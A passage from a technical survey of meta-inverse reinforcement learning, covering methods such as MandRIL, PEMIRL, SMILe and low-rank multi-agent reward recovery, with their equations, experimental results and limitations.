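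A learned starting point loses its influence as training continues. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) therefore also adds a penalty throughout training, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$, for moving the reward parameters $\theta$ away from the starting point $\theta_0$. The learner watches a single demonstration as it happens and updates the reward after every step. With so little data, a network could easily overfit.

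They tested this on three simulated robots that had to hold a target speed, and on simulated investors with different attitudes to risk. In each case, the algorithm first learned from 50 related tasks. After the full demonstration, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's was 78% to 92% smaller with the learned prior than without it. On the Half-Cheetah robot, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after seeing 40% of the demonstration, compared with more than 90% without the prior. The test tasks all lay well inside the range of the training tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works on unusual tasks. For example, the robots trained on speeds from 0 to 3 and were tested on speeds from 1.5 to 2.

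*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same nested updates to language model users' choices between pairs of answers, instead of demonstrations, to learn a reward for each user. Each reward is a weighted sum of two shared functions, and the algorithm learns both the functions and the starting weights. On a dataset of 1,287 people with about six conversations each, it predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, slightly better than the 64.2% from one reward for everyone. Fitting each user's weights without meta-learning gave 63.1%.

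Cai and colleagues also changed the outer update to give more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly. Without this change, the starting point may suit common preferences but adapt slowly to rare ones. The change raised accuracy by 0.4 points overall and by 0.7 points for the lowest-scoring tenth of new users.

*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies full MAML to ten demonstrations per training task, but adapts a policy rather than a reward. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) still cites MandRIL as its example of gradient-based meta-learning of rewards from demonstrations. All these methods need some data from each new task or user, whereas *BC-IRL* (2023) uses similar nested updates to learn a reward that works in new settings without further demonstrations.

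### The cost of finding a starting point

As with the gridworld penalty, the saving on new tasks depends on having demonstrations of earlier ones. In SpriteWorld, learning from scratch matched MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations, so MandRIL can save at most 19 per task. Each of the 1,000 training tasks needs at least two demonstrations, one for adaptation and one to hold out. If someone had to collect these 2,000 demonstrations just for training, MandRIL would need at least 106 new tasks to save more than that.

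Fewer training tasks may be enough if the tasks differ in only one respect, such as target speed. But a small set shows little about how tasks vary. Wang and colleagues trained on only two styles, and their success with a third does not show that the same starting point would work for a fourth.

Only MandRIL needs known dynamics and a finite list of states. Liu and Zhu's in-trajectory method handles continuous states by running its policy, as does AIRL, so both need an environment or simulator where the policy can run.

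All the methods for learning from demonstrations described here need task labels, because the outer update works only if the adaptation set and the held-out set reflect the same reward. If the labels in the toll-road example were shuffled, a trip on a toll road would provide no information about the held-out trips, and adapting to it would make the predictions worse on average. The best starting point would then be one whose predictions don't change in response to the demonstrations. Unlabelled data therefore need a different approach, such as inferring a hidden context variable from each demonstration, as in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025).

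## Inferring the task from a single demonstration

Without labels, an algorithm has to infer which task each demonstration shows. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this, PEMIRL (probabilistic embeddings for meta-inverse reinforcement learning), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. They wanted to avoid learning each reward from scratch or assuming that all the demonstrations show one task. PEMIRL trains on unlabelled demonstrations of related tasks and then infers the reward for a new task from a single demonstration.

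PEMIRL infers the task using a context variable $m$, a hidden number or vector that identifies the task a demonstration belongs to. If the tasks are trips to different places, $m$ might encode the coordinates of the destination. Grouping methods also infer a hidden label, but most fit a separate reward to each group. PEMIRL has one reward function that takes $m$ as an input, so demonstrations of every task help train it, and a destination halfway between two familiar ones doesn't need a new group.

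### Three networks

PEMIRL trains three neural networks together:

- The inference network $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$ takes a demonstration $\tau$ and gives a probability for each possible context.
- The reward network $f_\theta(s,a,m)$ gives the reward for an action in a state, in a given context.
- The policy network $\pi_\omega(a \mid s,m)$ gives the probability of each action in a given context.

For a new task, the analyst passes the one demonstration to the inference network and draws a context $\hat m$ from its output. The policy network can then act immediately in that context, or the analyst can train a new policy on the reward $f_\theta(s,a,\hat m)$, which is useful if the environment has changed. The reward network's weights stay the same, whereas MandRIL adapts its reward network to each new task by gradient steps.

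Yu and colleagues assume the tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. As in AIRL, they split the reward network into a reward term and a shaping term. Both terms take the context as an input.

### Why the reward could ignore the context

The reward network may ignore the context it is given. In the earlier fork-in-the-road example, task A's drivers go left 95% of the time, task B's drivers go left 5% of the time, and the two groups are equally large. If the inference network assigns one of two contexts at random, half of the demonstrations in each context go left. A reward that ignores the context $m$ and values both branches equally reproduces this split exactly, so AIRL's discriminator provides no training signal to correct it.

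*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) had already addressed this problem in imitation learning. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which is closely related to AIRL but trains a policy without recovering a reward, and gives the policy a hidden code as an extra input. Because training could leave the code with no effect on the policy, InfoGAIL adds a term for the mutual information between the code and the resulting behaviour. In a simple test with demonstrations of three circular paths, GAIL produced circles but blended the three patterns, while InfoGAIL linked each pattern to its own code.

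Li and colleagues assumed they knew in advance how common each code was. PEMIRL works without this assumption and applies the mutual information term to a reward instead of a policy.

Mutual information measures how much a trajectory reveals about the context that produced it:

$$I(m;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log p(m)\right].$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability of a context before anyone sees the trajectory, and $p_\theta(m \mid \tau)$ is its probability afterwards, assuming the trajectory came from someone who follows the reward $f_\theta$. At the fork, a reward that ignores $m$ gives a mutual information of zero, since a left turn is equally likely in both contexts. If the reward reproduces task A in one context and task B in the other, a left turn raises the probability of the first context from 0.5 to 0.95. The mutual information is then 0.49, out of a maximum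 of 0.69 for two equally common contexts.

### The training objective

PEMIRL maximises the mutual information subject to two conditions. First, in each context, the behaviour implied by the reward should match the demonstrations. Second, the inference network's output $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$ should match $p_\theta(m \mid \tau)$. Yu and colleagues measure each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Subtracting both from the mutual information gives

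$$I(m;\tau) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(\tau)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\,\|\,q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_E$ is the distribution of the demonstrations.

Written out, the last term is the average of $\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$. Subtracting it cancels the $\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau)$ in the mutual information, which is too hard to compute directly. Yu and colleagues also drop $\log p(m)$ as a constant. The networks therefore maximise

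$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid m)}\big[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big].$$

The first term is maximum entropy IRL with the context as an extra input, and AIRL can approximate it. The second, the information term, is high when the inference network can identify from a trajectory which context produced it. At the fork, the information term is at most −0.69 if the reward ignores the context and −0.20 if the reward separates the two tasks.

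### Estimating the objective from samples

Computing the information term requires contexts and trajectories. Nobody knows how common each context is, so PEMIRL draws a demonstration at random and infers its context. To get a trajectory for that context, it runs the policy network. One round of training has six steps:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations and infer a context for each demonstration in the first batch.
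2. Run the policy in each of these contexts, keeping the context fixed throughout the run.
3. Train the inference network to recover the contexts from the policy's runs.
4. Adjust the reward network so that the runs reveal more about their contexts.
5. Adjust the reward network again, as in AIRL, so that it better separates the second batch of demonstrations from the policy's runs. Each demonstration comes with its own inferred context.
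6. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning.

The fourth step is the least obvious, because changing the reward also changes which trajectories are likely. Yu and colleagues derive the gradient of the information term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\tau}\left[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\left(\sum_t \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_t,a_t,m) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s'_t,a'_t,m)\Big]\right)\right],$$

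where $\tau'$ is another trajectory from the same context. The effect is to raise the reward of trajectories that identify their context better than average, relative to the others. Suppose the policy goes left 70% of the time in the first context and 30% in the second. A left turn then points to the first context with probability 0.7, and a right turn with only 0.3. The update therefore raises the reward for going left in the first context, which drives the behaviour in the two contexts further apart.

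The gradient is exact on average only if the policy has finished learning the current reward, which it rarely has during training. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics. The model makes a trajectory's probability rise exponentially with its reward, even when the reward comes from luck. If an action leads to a reward of 3 or 0 with equal odds, the model gives the reward of 3 a probability of 95%. No policy can make it more likely than 50%, so the policy's runs are no longer samples from the model.

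Drawing contexts from the inference network creates another weakness. In InfoGAIL, the frequencies of the contexts are fixed, so the term $\log p(m)$ is constant, but here the frequencies depend on the network. If the network put every demonstration in the same context, that context would be trivial to recover and the information term would reach its maximum, even though the reward did not distinguish between the tasks. Yu and colleagues start with an inference network they have already trained for imitation, which probably helps to avoid this.

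### Copying a demonstrated task

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated environments. In the point maze, a small object has to get round a barrier to a goal. An ant has to walk forwards or backwards. Of the two robot arms, one has to sweep an object and the other has to push a mug to a target. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true rewards. For the maze and the two arms, the researchers used 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different goals. The ant had only two tasks, one for each direction.

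PEMIRL was compared with AIRL fitted to all the demonstrations at once, and with two imitation methods that also infer a context from unlabelled demonstrations. Meta-IL learns to copy the demonstrated actions in each context, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator. In the first test, each method used the policy it had already learned. The table shows the average total reward on the test tasks:

| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pusher |
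|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL on merged data | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random actions | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL did best on the sweeper but only matched the better of the two imitation methods on the other tasks. AIRL did much worse than PEMIRL on every task, as expected, because it fits one reward to different goals. In these tests, recovering a reward therefore has little advantage over imitation if the dynamics never change, and imitation is simpler.

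### Moving the barrier and disabling the ant

The second test measured reward transfer. After showing each method one demonstration of a task, the researchers changed the environment but kept the goal. In the maze, they moved the barrier from the left to the right, so that copying the demonstrated route no longer worked. For the ant, they repeated Fu and colleagues' test with two disabled front legs. They ran the existing policies in the changed environment and, separately, trained new policies there on the learned rewards:

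| What the method supplied | Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | Meta-IL | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| | Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| | PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Reward for a new policy | AIRL on merged data | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| | Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| | PEMIRL | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| True reward | Demonstrator | −5.37 | 331.17 |

Only the policies trained on PEMIRL's reward succeeded. In the maze, they performed nearly as well as the demonstrator, while Yu and colleagues report that Meta-IL's policy got stuck at the barrier. PEMIRL's existing policy also failed, so the improvement came from retraining on its reward. The disabled ant turned towards the demonstrated direction and walked on its two healthy legs. Its score was 46% of the demonstrator's, similar to the 41% that AIRL reached in Fu and colleagues' single-task version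 of the test.

These results are good evidence that the reward contained the goal and not just the route. They are weaker evidence that PEMIRL beats other ways of learning rewards, because no method it was compared with had both a context and a proper reward. AIRL had no context to tell the goals apart. Meta-InfoGAIL had one, but Yu and colleagues used its discriminator as the reward, and that discriminator becomes uninformative once the policy matches the demonstrations. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, made a similar criticism but accepted that there was little else to compare with at the time. Even so, the researchers could have fitted AIRL to the new demonstration alone, which would have shown how much PEMIRL gained from the other tasks.

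Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the barrier stayed in the same place throughout training. If it had moved between training tasks, the imitation methods might have learned policies that could handle a new position. The comparison therefore covers unanticipated changes, where a reward has the greatest advantage.

Training a new policy on PEMIRL's reward took 5.4 million simulated steps in the changed maze and 18 million for the disabled ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million on the true reward. Before that, training the three networks took about 32 million steps in the maze and 13.8 million for the ant. One demonstration of a new task is therefore enough only if the analyst also has a simulator and demonstrations of many similar tasks.

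### Which parts of the method matter

Yu and colleagues also tested the method without the information term in the maze with the moved barrier. The score fell from −14.13 to −39.24, which is worse than AIRL's score without context. The first reviewer had doubted that the term was necessary, because the discriminator also receives the context and could learn to penalise a policy that ignores it. The test doesn't fully settle this question, because only the information term trains the inference network in the published algorithm, so removing the term also removes that network's training signal. Testing the reviewer's suggestion would require training the inference network through the discriminator instead.

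The score of −14.13 for the full method is also puzzling, since the main results give −9.04 for what appears to be the same test. The gap is more than four times the standard deviation of either result, and the paper doesn't explain it. Both scores are far better than the best rival's −28.61, but PEMIRL falls short of the demonstrator by 3.7 if the score is −9.04 and by 8.8 if it is −14.13. Yu and colleagues released code that includes scripts for training on the maze and retraining with the barrier moved, so other researchers can check.

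The number of dimensions in the context mattered less. Yu and colleagues say the true number for this maze is three. PEMIRL scored −14.13 with three dimensions, −15.41 with five and −10.58 with one. These results are reassuring for an analyst who doesn't know the right number, and they show that a context can be useful without having the same structure as the tasks.

The researchers also added random movement to the maze, which breaks the assumption of deterministic dynamics. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. However, the movement was small, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in a 60 by 100 cm maze.

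### What the context might record instead

No theorem guarantees that the inferred context corresponds to the task. The information term rewards any difference in behaviour that the context can predict, even if the difference is due to chance. Suppose the drivers at a fork have no preference between the two roads and turn left half the time. With two equally common contexts, PEMIRL's objective is highest when one context means "went left" and the other means "went right". All the demonstrations in each context then go the same way, so the learned reward implies a strong preference that no driver has.

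Mixed tasks can cause the same error. If A's and B's drivers each pass only one fork, sorting the demonstrations by turn raises the information term to 0, compared with −0.20 for the true tasks. The 5% of A's drivers who turned right would then get B's context. Longer demonstrations help separate real tasks, because a context that records only the first turn leaves the later turns of A's and B's drivers mixed. Longer demonstrations don't help if all the drivers are indifferent.

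Yu and colleagues' experiments largely avoided this problem, since the demonstrators were trained policies whose main differences came from their goals. Recordings of people contain many more differences unrelated to goals. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), an evaluation of IRL on Arctic shipping, makes the related criticism that the usual benchmarks test whether a model can recover hidden variation that is known to exist, but not whether differences in natural behaviour require a hidden variable.

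The tests also required little generalisation. The first reviewer noted that the maze's test goals were probably close to some of the training goals, and that the ant had the same two tasks in training and testing.

### Using labels to check the context

*SMILe*, by Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, appeared at the same conference. Its method also infers a context from demonstrations, but requires the demonstrations to be grouped by task. It has no information term. The discriminator trains the network that turns demonstrations into a context, much as the reviewer had suggested for PEMIRL, and the policy has to use whatever context results.

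Task labels make it safer to infer the context from one demonstration, because SMILe can then compare the policy with other demonstrations of the same task. A chance left turn in the first demonstration doesn't help predict the others, so recording it in the context doesn't help the discriminator. SMILe also reuses old runs of the policy, so it needs less simulation.

SMILe could learn about dynamics as well as goals from demonstrations. In one test, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues changed the physical properties of a simulated two-legged walker, with 50 versions for training and 25 for testing. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 matches a policy trained only on the standard walker and 1 matches an expert trained on the version being tested. After one demonstration of a new version, SMILe scored 0.71, while a policy that copied actions scored −0.40. On a running robot with different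 target speeds, SMILe's average error was 0.18 with four demonstrations per training task, compared with 0.93 for copying.

Another task required several demonstrations. The ant saw two lists of four numbers and had to walk to one of two targets, depending on a hidden rule that differed between tasks. Given one to eight demonstrations of the rule in use, SMILe chose the correct target 68% of the time, while copying stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

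All these tests measured the policy. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues themselves say that adversarial methods of this kind are more accurately called imitation learning when they recover only a policy. SMILe's results show that a discriminator can train a useful context without an information term when labels are available. They do not show that SMILe's reward would work for a new policy after the barrier has moved.

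### Contexts with several parts

In *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022) criticised PEMIRL because its single context vector doesn't show how the factors behind a task relate to each other. They proposed that the analyst specify the factors and label the demonstrations with them. A driver's context, for example, could consist of the traffic rule (keep left or keep right) and the intention (go straight, turn left or turn right).

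The method arranges the factors in a graph and gives each factor its own small network, with separate weights for each value. To compute a reward, it passes the state's features through the networks along one path in the graph. Every demonstration on the left side of the road trains the "keep left" weights, whatever the driver's intention. With three factors of ten values each, there are 1,000 possible contexts but only 30 sets of value-specific weights.

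Gao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. At junctions, their method's predicted routes were on average 0.23 metres from the demonstrated ones, compared with 0.43 metres for a method that shared little data between contexts and 2.25 metres for a single reward network. All three methods received the same context labels, so the labels alone can't explain the differences.

The method needs known dynamics and a finite set of states, and the researchers didn't compare it with PEMIRL. It also relies on the analyst to choose the right factors. If drivers differ in something the graph leaves out, such as how much they dislike tolls, the method merges their preferences.

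Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to unlabelled data and tried to discover part of this structure automatically. Their method infers one context for the whole demonstration, which represents the task, and another for each step, which represents the skill in use, such as opening a cabinet or moving a kettle. Different tasks can share skills, so a demonstration of one kitchen task can help with another that uses the same cabinet. Separate information terms tie the behaviour to the task and to the skills.

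In four simulations, the method outperformed PEMIRL, SMILe and a gradient-based imitation method. One simulation used human demonstrations of 24 kitchen tasks, each a different sequence of four steps. The method reached 88% of the expert's score there, while a version without the task context reached 21%. The researchers chose multi-stage tasks for all four simulations, and such tasks suit a method that learns skills.

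These results provide little evidence about how well the method infers a new task from a demonstration. The method assumes that the analyst knows how the task contexts are distributed, and in the tests the researchers supplied the context for each new task. They evaluated the policies and skills but not the recovered rewards. The system has five networks, and Chen, Tamboli and colleagues call its complexity the main limitation because they had to tune how often to train each part.

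### Contexts in large populations

PEMIRL treats each demonstrator as acting alone, but a taxi driver's best choice depends on where the other taxis are. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* extends PEMIRL to such cases using mean-field games, which simplify a large population by letting each agent respond to the overall distribution of agents instead of to every other agent individually. The method keeps PEMIRL's objective and adds that distribution as an input to the reward. Each context can have a different distribution, so the method estimates each one by counting the states in the demonstrations, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that context.

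In simulations of virus infection, malware and investment by competing firms, the learned policies came close to the demonstrators'. Two earlier methods that assume a single reward for the whole population did much worse. The simulated demonstrations came from several contexts, so this comparison again mainly shows how much performance suffers from merging them.

The paper also applies the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, with two contexts meant to capture preferences such as trip length. Compared with an earlier pricing model, the new prices raised drivers' average profit by 2.8%, or about 13 cents a ride, while the number of passengers fell by 0.4%. The comparison used a profit function that includes the new context variable, so the size of the gain depends on whether that function is right. The researchers set the number of contexts to two in advance, and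 a higher profit does not show that drivers have two kinds of preference.

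## Filling the gaps in one task's data from other tasks

A driver's records contain no information about roads the driver has never used. Gleave and Habryka's penalty fills this gap with the average of the other drivers' rewards, which is a poor guess for an unusual driver. Tran and colleagues' method makes a separate prediction for each driver, based on how that driver's choices compare with other drivers' choices in places they have both been. If one driver reacts twice as strongly as another to tolls in the city centre, the method can predict that the first driver will also react twice as strongly to tolls at the airport.

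The method takes labelled records of many agents that share one environment but have different rewards. Unlike AIRL and PEMIRL, it learns the rewards without running any policies, so it needs no simulator at that stage. It assumes that a few shared patterns, mixed in different proportions, account for every agent's choices.

### A table with a missing entry

The method describes choices by their logits. The logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is the log-odds of choosing it over a fixed reference action $a_0$:

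$$\Theta_{i,(s,a)} = \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)}.$$

These numbers form a table with one row for each agent $i$ and one column for each state and action. Tran and colleagues assume that

$$\Theta_{i,(s,a)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a),$$

where the $\phi_j$ are $k$ patterns that all the agents share and $W_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s weight on pattern $j$. Such a table has rank at most $k$, and "low-rank" means that $k$ is much smaller than the number of agents. With 128 agents, 1,000 states and two actions, an unrestricted table has 128,000 logits to estimate. Four patterns reduce this to 4,512 numbers.

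Suppose there are two agents, two states, two actions and a single pattern. Agent 1 has logits of 1 and 2 in the two states. Agent 2 has a logit of 2 in the first state and has never visited the second:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | ? |

With one pattern, the rows must be proportional. Agent 2's weight is twice agent 1's, so the missing logit must be 4, and agent 2 would choose the action 98% of the time. If each agent were fitted separately, there would be no data for this entry. A penalty on distance from the mean would give agent 2 the same logit as agent 1, which is 2, or a probability of 88%.

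With two patterns, the same table does not determine the missing entry, because any number there gives a table of rank two or less. Adding agents helps only if they have the right mix of weights on the two patterns. Suppose agent 3 has a weight of 1 on both patterns and has never been to some state. Two other agents have been there often, with weights of 1 and 2 on the first pattern and zero on the second. Their logits for an action in that state are 2 and 4. These logits imply that the first pattern has a value of 2 there, but they contain no information about the second. If the second pattern's value is −4, agent 3 would choose the action 12% of the time. If it is 1, agent 3 would choose it 95% of the time.

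Visits by an agent with a different mix of weights can settle this, but more visits by the same two agents can't. Together, the agents that visit each state must cover all the patterns. Each agent must also visit enough different states to reveal all its weights.

### Fitting all the policies together

The first stage estimates the weights and patterns from everyone's choices at once, by minimising

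$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_{i_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert \Phi\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $n$ is the total number of recorded decisions, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights and pattern values. This is an ordinary classification problem, predicting an action from a state and an agent's label, so it involves no planning. In continuous environments, a neural network computes the patterns from the state.

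For a given table, the smallest possible value of $\frac{1}{2}(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert\Phi\rVert^2)$ is the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern, so the penalty tends to favour tables with few patterns.

A smaller nuclear norm does not always mean a lower rank, however. In the two-agent table, filling the gap with 4 gives a nuclear norm of 5 and needs only one pattern, while filling it with 1 gives a nuclear norm of 4 but needs two. With plenty of data and a weak penalty, a fit with $k=1$ puts about 4 in the gap, and a fit with $k=2$ puts about 1 there. The predicted probability falls from 98% to 73%, so in a table this small the prediction depends on the analyst's choice of $k$.

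### From patterns to rewards

The second stage builds on a method for single tasks called GenPQR, which van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. A policy leaves one number per state of its reward undetermined. GenPQR fixes these numbers with a normalisation, a condition that the reward must satisfy in every state:

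$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

The analyst chooses the reference policy $\mu$ and the function $g$. If $\mu$ always picks the same action, this is the economists' anchor. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g$ is zero, the rewards of the actions in each state must average zero. GenPQR then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the log-policy $u(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Find the function $q$ that satisfies $q(s,a) = u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\sum_b \mu(b \mid s')\,q(s',b)\big]$.
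3. Set the reward to $r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,q(s,b) + g(s)$.

The second step computes the value of following $\mu$ if $u - g$ were the reward. Repeated regression on recorded transitions can estimate this value without a model of the dynamics. Rare anchor actions cause less trouble for GenPQR than for DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates a key quantity only from the transitions where the demonstrator took the anchor action. In one simulation with 1,000 trajectories and a rare anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.76 and DeepPQR's was 1.48.

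When $g$ is zero, the second and third steps are linear: the reward for a weighted sum of patterns is the same weighted sum of the patterns' rewards. Tran and colleagues therefore apply these steps once to each pattern, giving $r_{\phi_j}$, and recombine the results:

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\, r_{\phi_j}.$$

With 128 agents and four patterns, this means solving four problems instead of 128. Transitions from all the agents help to solve each problem, since the agents share the same dynamics. A new agent needs only its own four weights.

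This recombination uses logits, but GenPQR needs log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus $\log \sum_b \exp \Theta_{i,(s,b)}$. Tran and colleagues leave out the subtracted term. It is not a weighted sum of the patterns, so including it would require a separate solution for every agent. Leaving it out is harmless if all the actions in a state lead to the same next states, but otherwise it can change the reward.

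In the earlier two-state example, suppose the rewards of "stay" and "move" average zero in each state. GenPQR's exact reward then predicts that the agent will stay in X 53% of the time after someone blocks the exit. The shortcut predicts 41% if "move" is the reference action and 59% if "stay" is. With "move" as the reference, the shortcut's reward also fails to reproduce the original behaviour, since it implies that the agent stays in X 37% of the time instead of 50%.

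The shortcut harmed the results much less in the researchers' simulations, which compared it with the exact calculation in 12 settings. The exact calculation recovered the rewards better in five settings and worse in five, with no clear difference in the other two. It took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as the shortcut with five or eight agents, and the gap widens as agents are added.

### Why the patterns describe policies

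It may seem more natural to assume that the *rewards* are low-rank, for example because everyone cares about the same few features. Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their learner explores an environment that several tasks share, observes some of the rewards and uses the low-rank structure to estimate the rest. In IRL nobody observes the rewards, so an analyst can't check their rank directly.

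Because choices are observable, an analyst can hold back some of each agent's decisions, fit the table with different values of $k$ and see which value best predicts them. But those decisions all come from states that the agent visits, so the check does not show that the same patterns hold in states the agent does not visit.

Low-rank rewards do not guarantee low-rank logits either, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a driver can end a trip at one junction for no reward or continue to a second, where turning left earns $w$ and turning right earns nothing. Without discounting, the logit for turning left is $w$ and the logit for continuing is $\log(1+e^w)$. A driver with $w=1$ has logits of 1 and 1.31, and a driver with $w=2$ has logits of 2 and 2.13. The second driver's rewards are double the first's, but only the logit for turning left doubles. If the second driver had never visited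 the first junction, a model with a single pattern would double the first driver's logit there to 2.63 and predict a 93% chance of continuing, while the true chance is 89%.

The error is small here, and extra patterns can fit such curvature in larger tables. In a simulated recommender system, accuracy stopped improving at four patterns, the number of features in the true rewards, but in simulations of driving and navigation it kept improving beyond four. Using too few patterns made the results worse gradually.

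Shehab, Tercan and Ozay use low rank to resolve ambiguity in the reward in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They study a single agent whose reward changes over time and build a table with one column of rewards for each time step. Many such tables fit the agent's policy, so they choose the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which favours low rank. Tran and colleagues instead use low rank to fill gaps in the data and need a normalisation to resolve the ambiguity.

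Shehab and co-authors tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with known dynamics, where the agent's interest in a home square and a water square drifted over time. They learned the rewards from the agent's exact policy, then added barriers or "sticky" squares that were hard to leave. With barriers, a policy trained on the learned rewards had a log-likelihood of −1.252 on the agent's new behaviour, compared with −1.250 for the true rewards and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. With sticky squares, the scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.278, in the same order.

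Real demonstrations give only an estimate of the policy, and small errors can hide the structure. A related algorithm in the same paper looks for the fewest reward changes that can explain the behaviour. It found all five changes every time with 8 million trajectories, but only about one with 200,000.

### The coverage condition

For their guarantee, Tran and colleagues need to know whether the data would reveal any mistake in the fitted table. Let $d_{i,s}$ be the share of all recorded decisions that come from agent $i$ in state $s$, and let $\Delta$ be a table of errors in the logits. They define coverage as

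$$c_0 = \min_{\Delta}\; \frac{\sum_{i,s} d_{i,s}\,\lVert \Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,s} \lVert \Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2},$$

and require it to be above zero. The numerator counts each error in proportion to how often the data include that agent in that state, and the denominator counts all errors equally. The minimum covers only the errors that the penalised fit could plausibly make. To define these, the researchers split each error into a part that keeps either the true patterns or the true mix of agents, and a part that keeps neither. An error is plausible if the nuclear norm of the second part is at most three times that of the first.

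If $c_0$ is positive, every plausible error changes the prediction for some agent in some state that the agent visits. This condition allows some gaps, but fewer than the two-agent table suggests. It fails for that table, even though strictly limiting the fit to one pattern determines the missing 4. The guarantee covers a fit with only the nuclear-norm penalty, and that fit would put about 1 in the gap. In the paper's example of an acceptable gap, the missing logit and the agent's logit in the other state are both zero, so the penalty pulls the entry towards its correct value.

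The definition also implies a minimum number of agents. With one pattern, an agent can have an unvisited state only if that agent accounts for less than a tenth of the total squared weight. If every agent has such a state, there must be more than ten agents, and with $k$ patterns there must be more than $10k$. The main simulations had four patterns and only five or eight agents. Those agents choose every action occasionally, so some might eventually reach their unvisited states. The condition could then hold, but $c_0$ would be very small.

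When the condition holds and $n$ is large, the total error in the logits satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert \hat\Theta - \Theta^\star \rVert \;\le\; \frac{C}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu\,\log\big(2(N+SA)/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

where $N$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of agents, states and actions. The factor $\nu$ is larger when the data are concentrated on one agent or one state, and $C$ depends on the number of actions and the largest logit. The limit on the error halves when the amount of data quadruples, and it doubles when coverage halves.

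A further result bounds the value an agent would lose in a new environment by following a policy trained on the recovered reward. The bound depends on the error in the logits, how far ahead the agent plans, and how much the reward calculation magnifies errors in the states the new policy visits.

These guarantees assume a finite number of states, known dynamics and exact reward calculation, so they don't cover the shortcut or the neural networks that the researchers used in practice. The constant $C$ is also very large, about 39 million with two actions and logits no larger than 4. The bound therefore describes how the error shrinks, but an analyst can't use it to decide how many demonstrations to collect. In a simulation, the error changed with the amount of data and the number of states as the bound predicts.

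### Removing the agents that matter

Tran and colleagues tested the idea behind the condition by deleting data. In selected states, they removed observations of the agents who contributed the most information about one particular mix of patterns. In matched control states, they removed the same number of observations without targeting those agents. They left a third set of states untouched.

The error for the targeted mix grew steadily as they deleted more data, and the extra error compared with the control states was concentrated in that mix. The loss therefore came from which agents were missing, not just from having less data. A few visits by an unusual agent can thus be more useful to someone collecting demonstrations than many visits by typical ones.

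### Separate, merged, grouped and low-rank fitting
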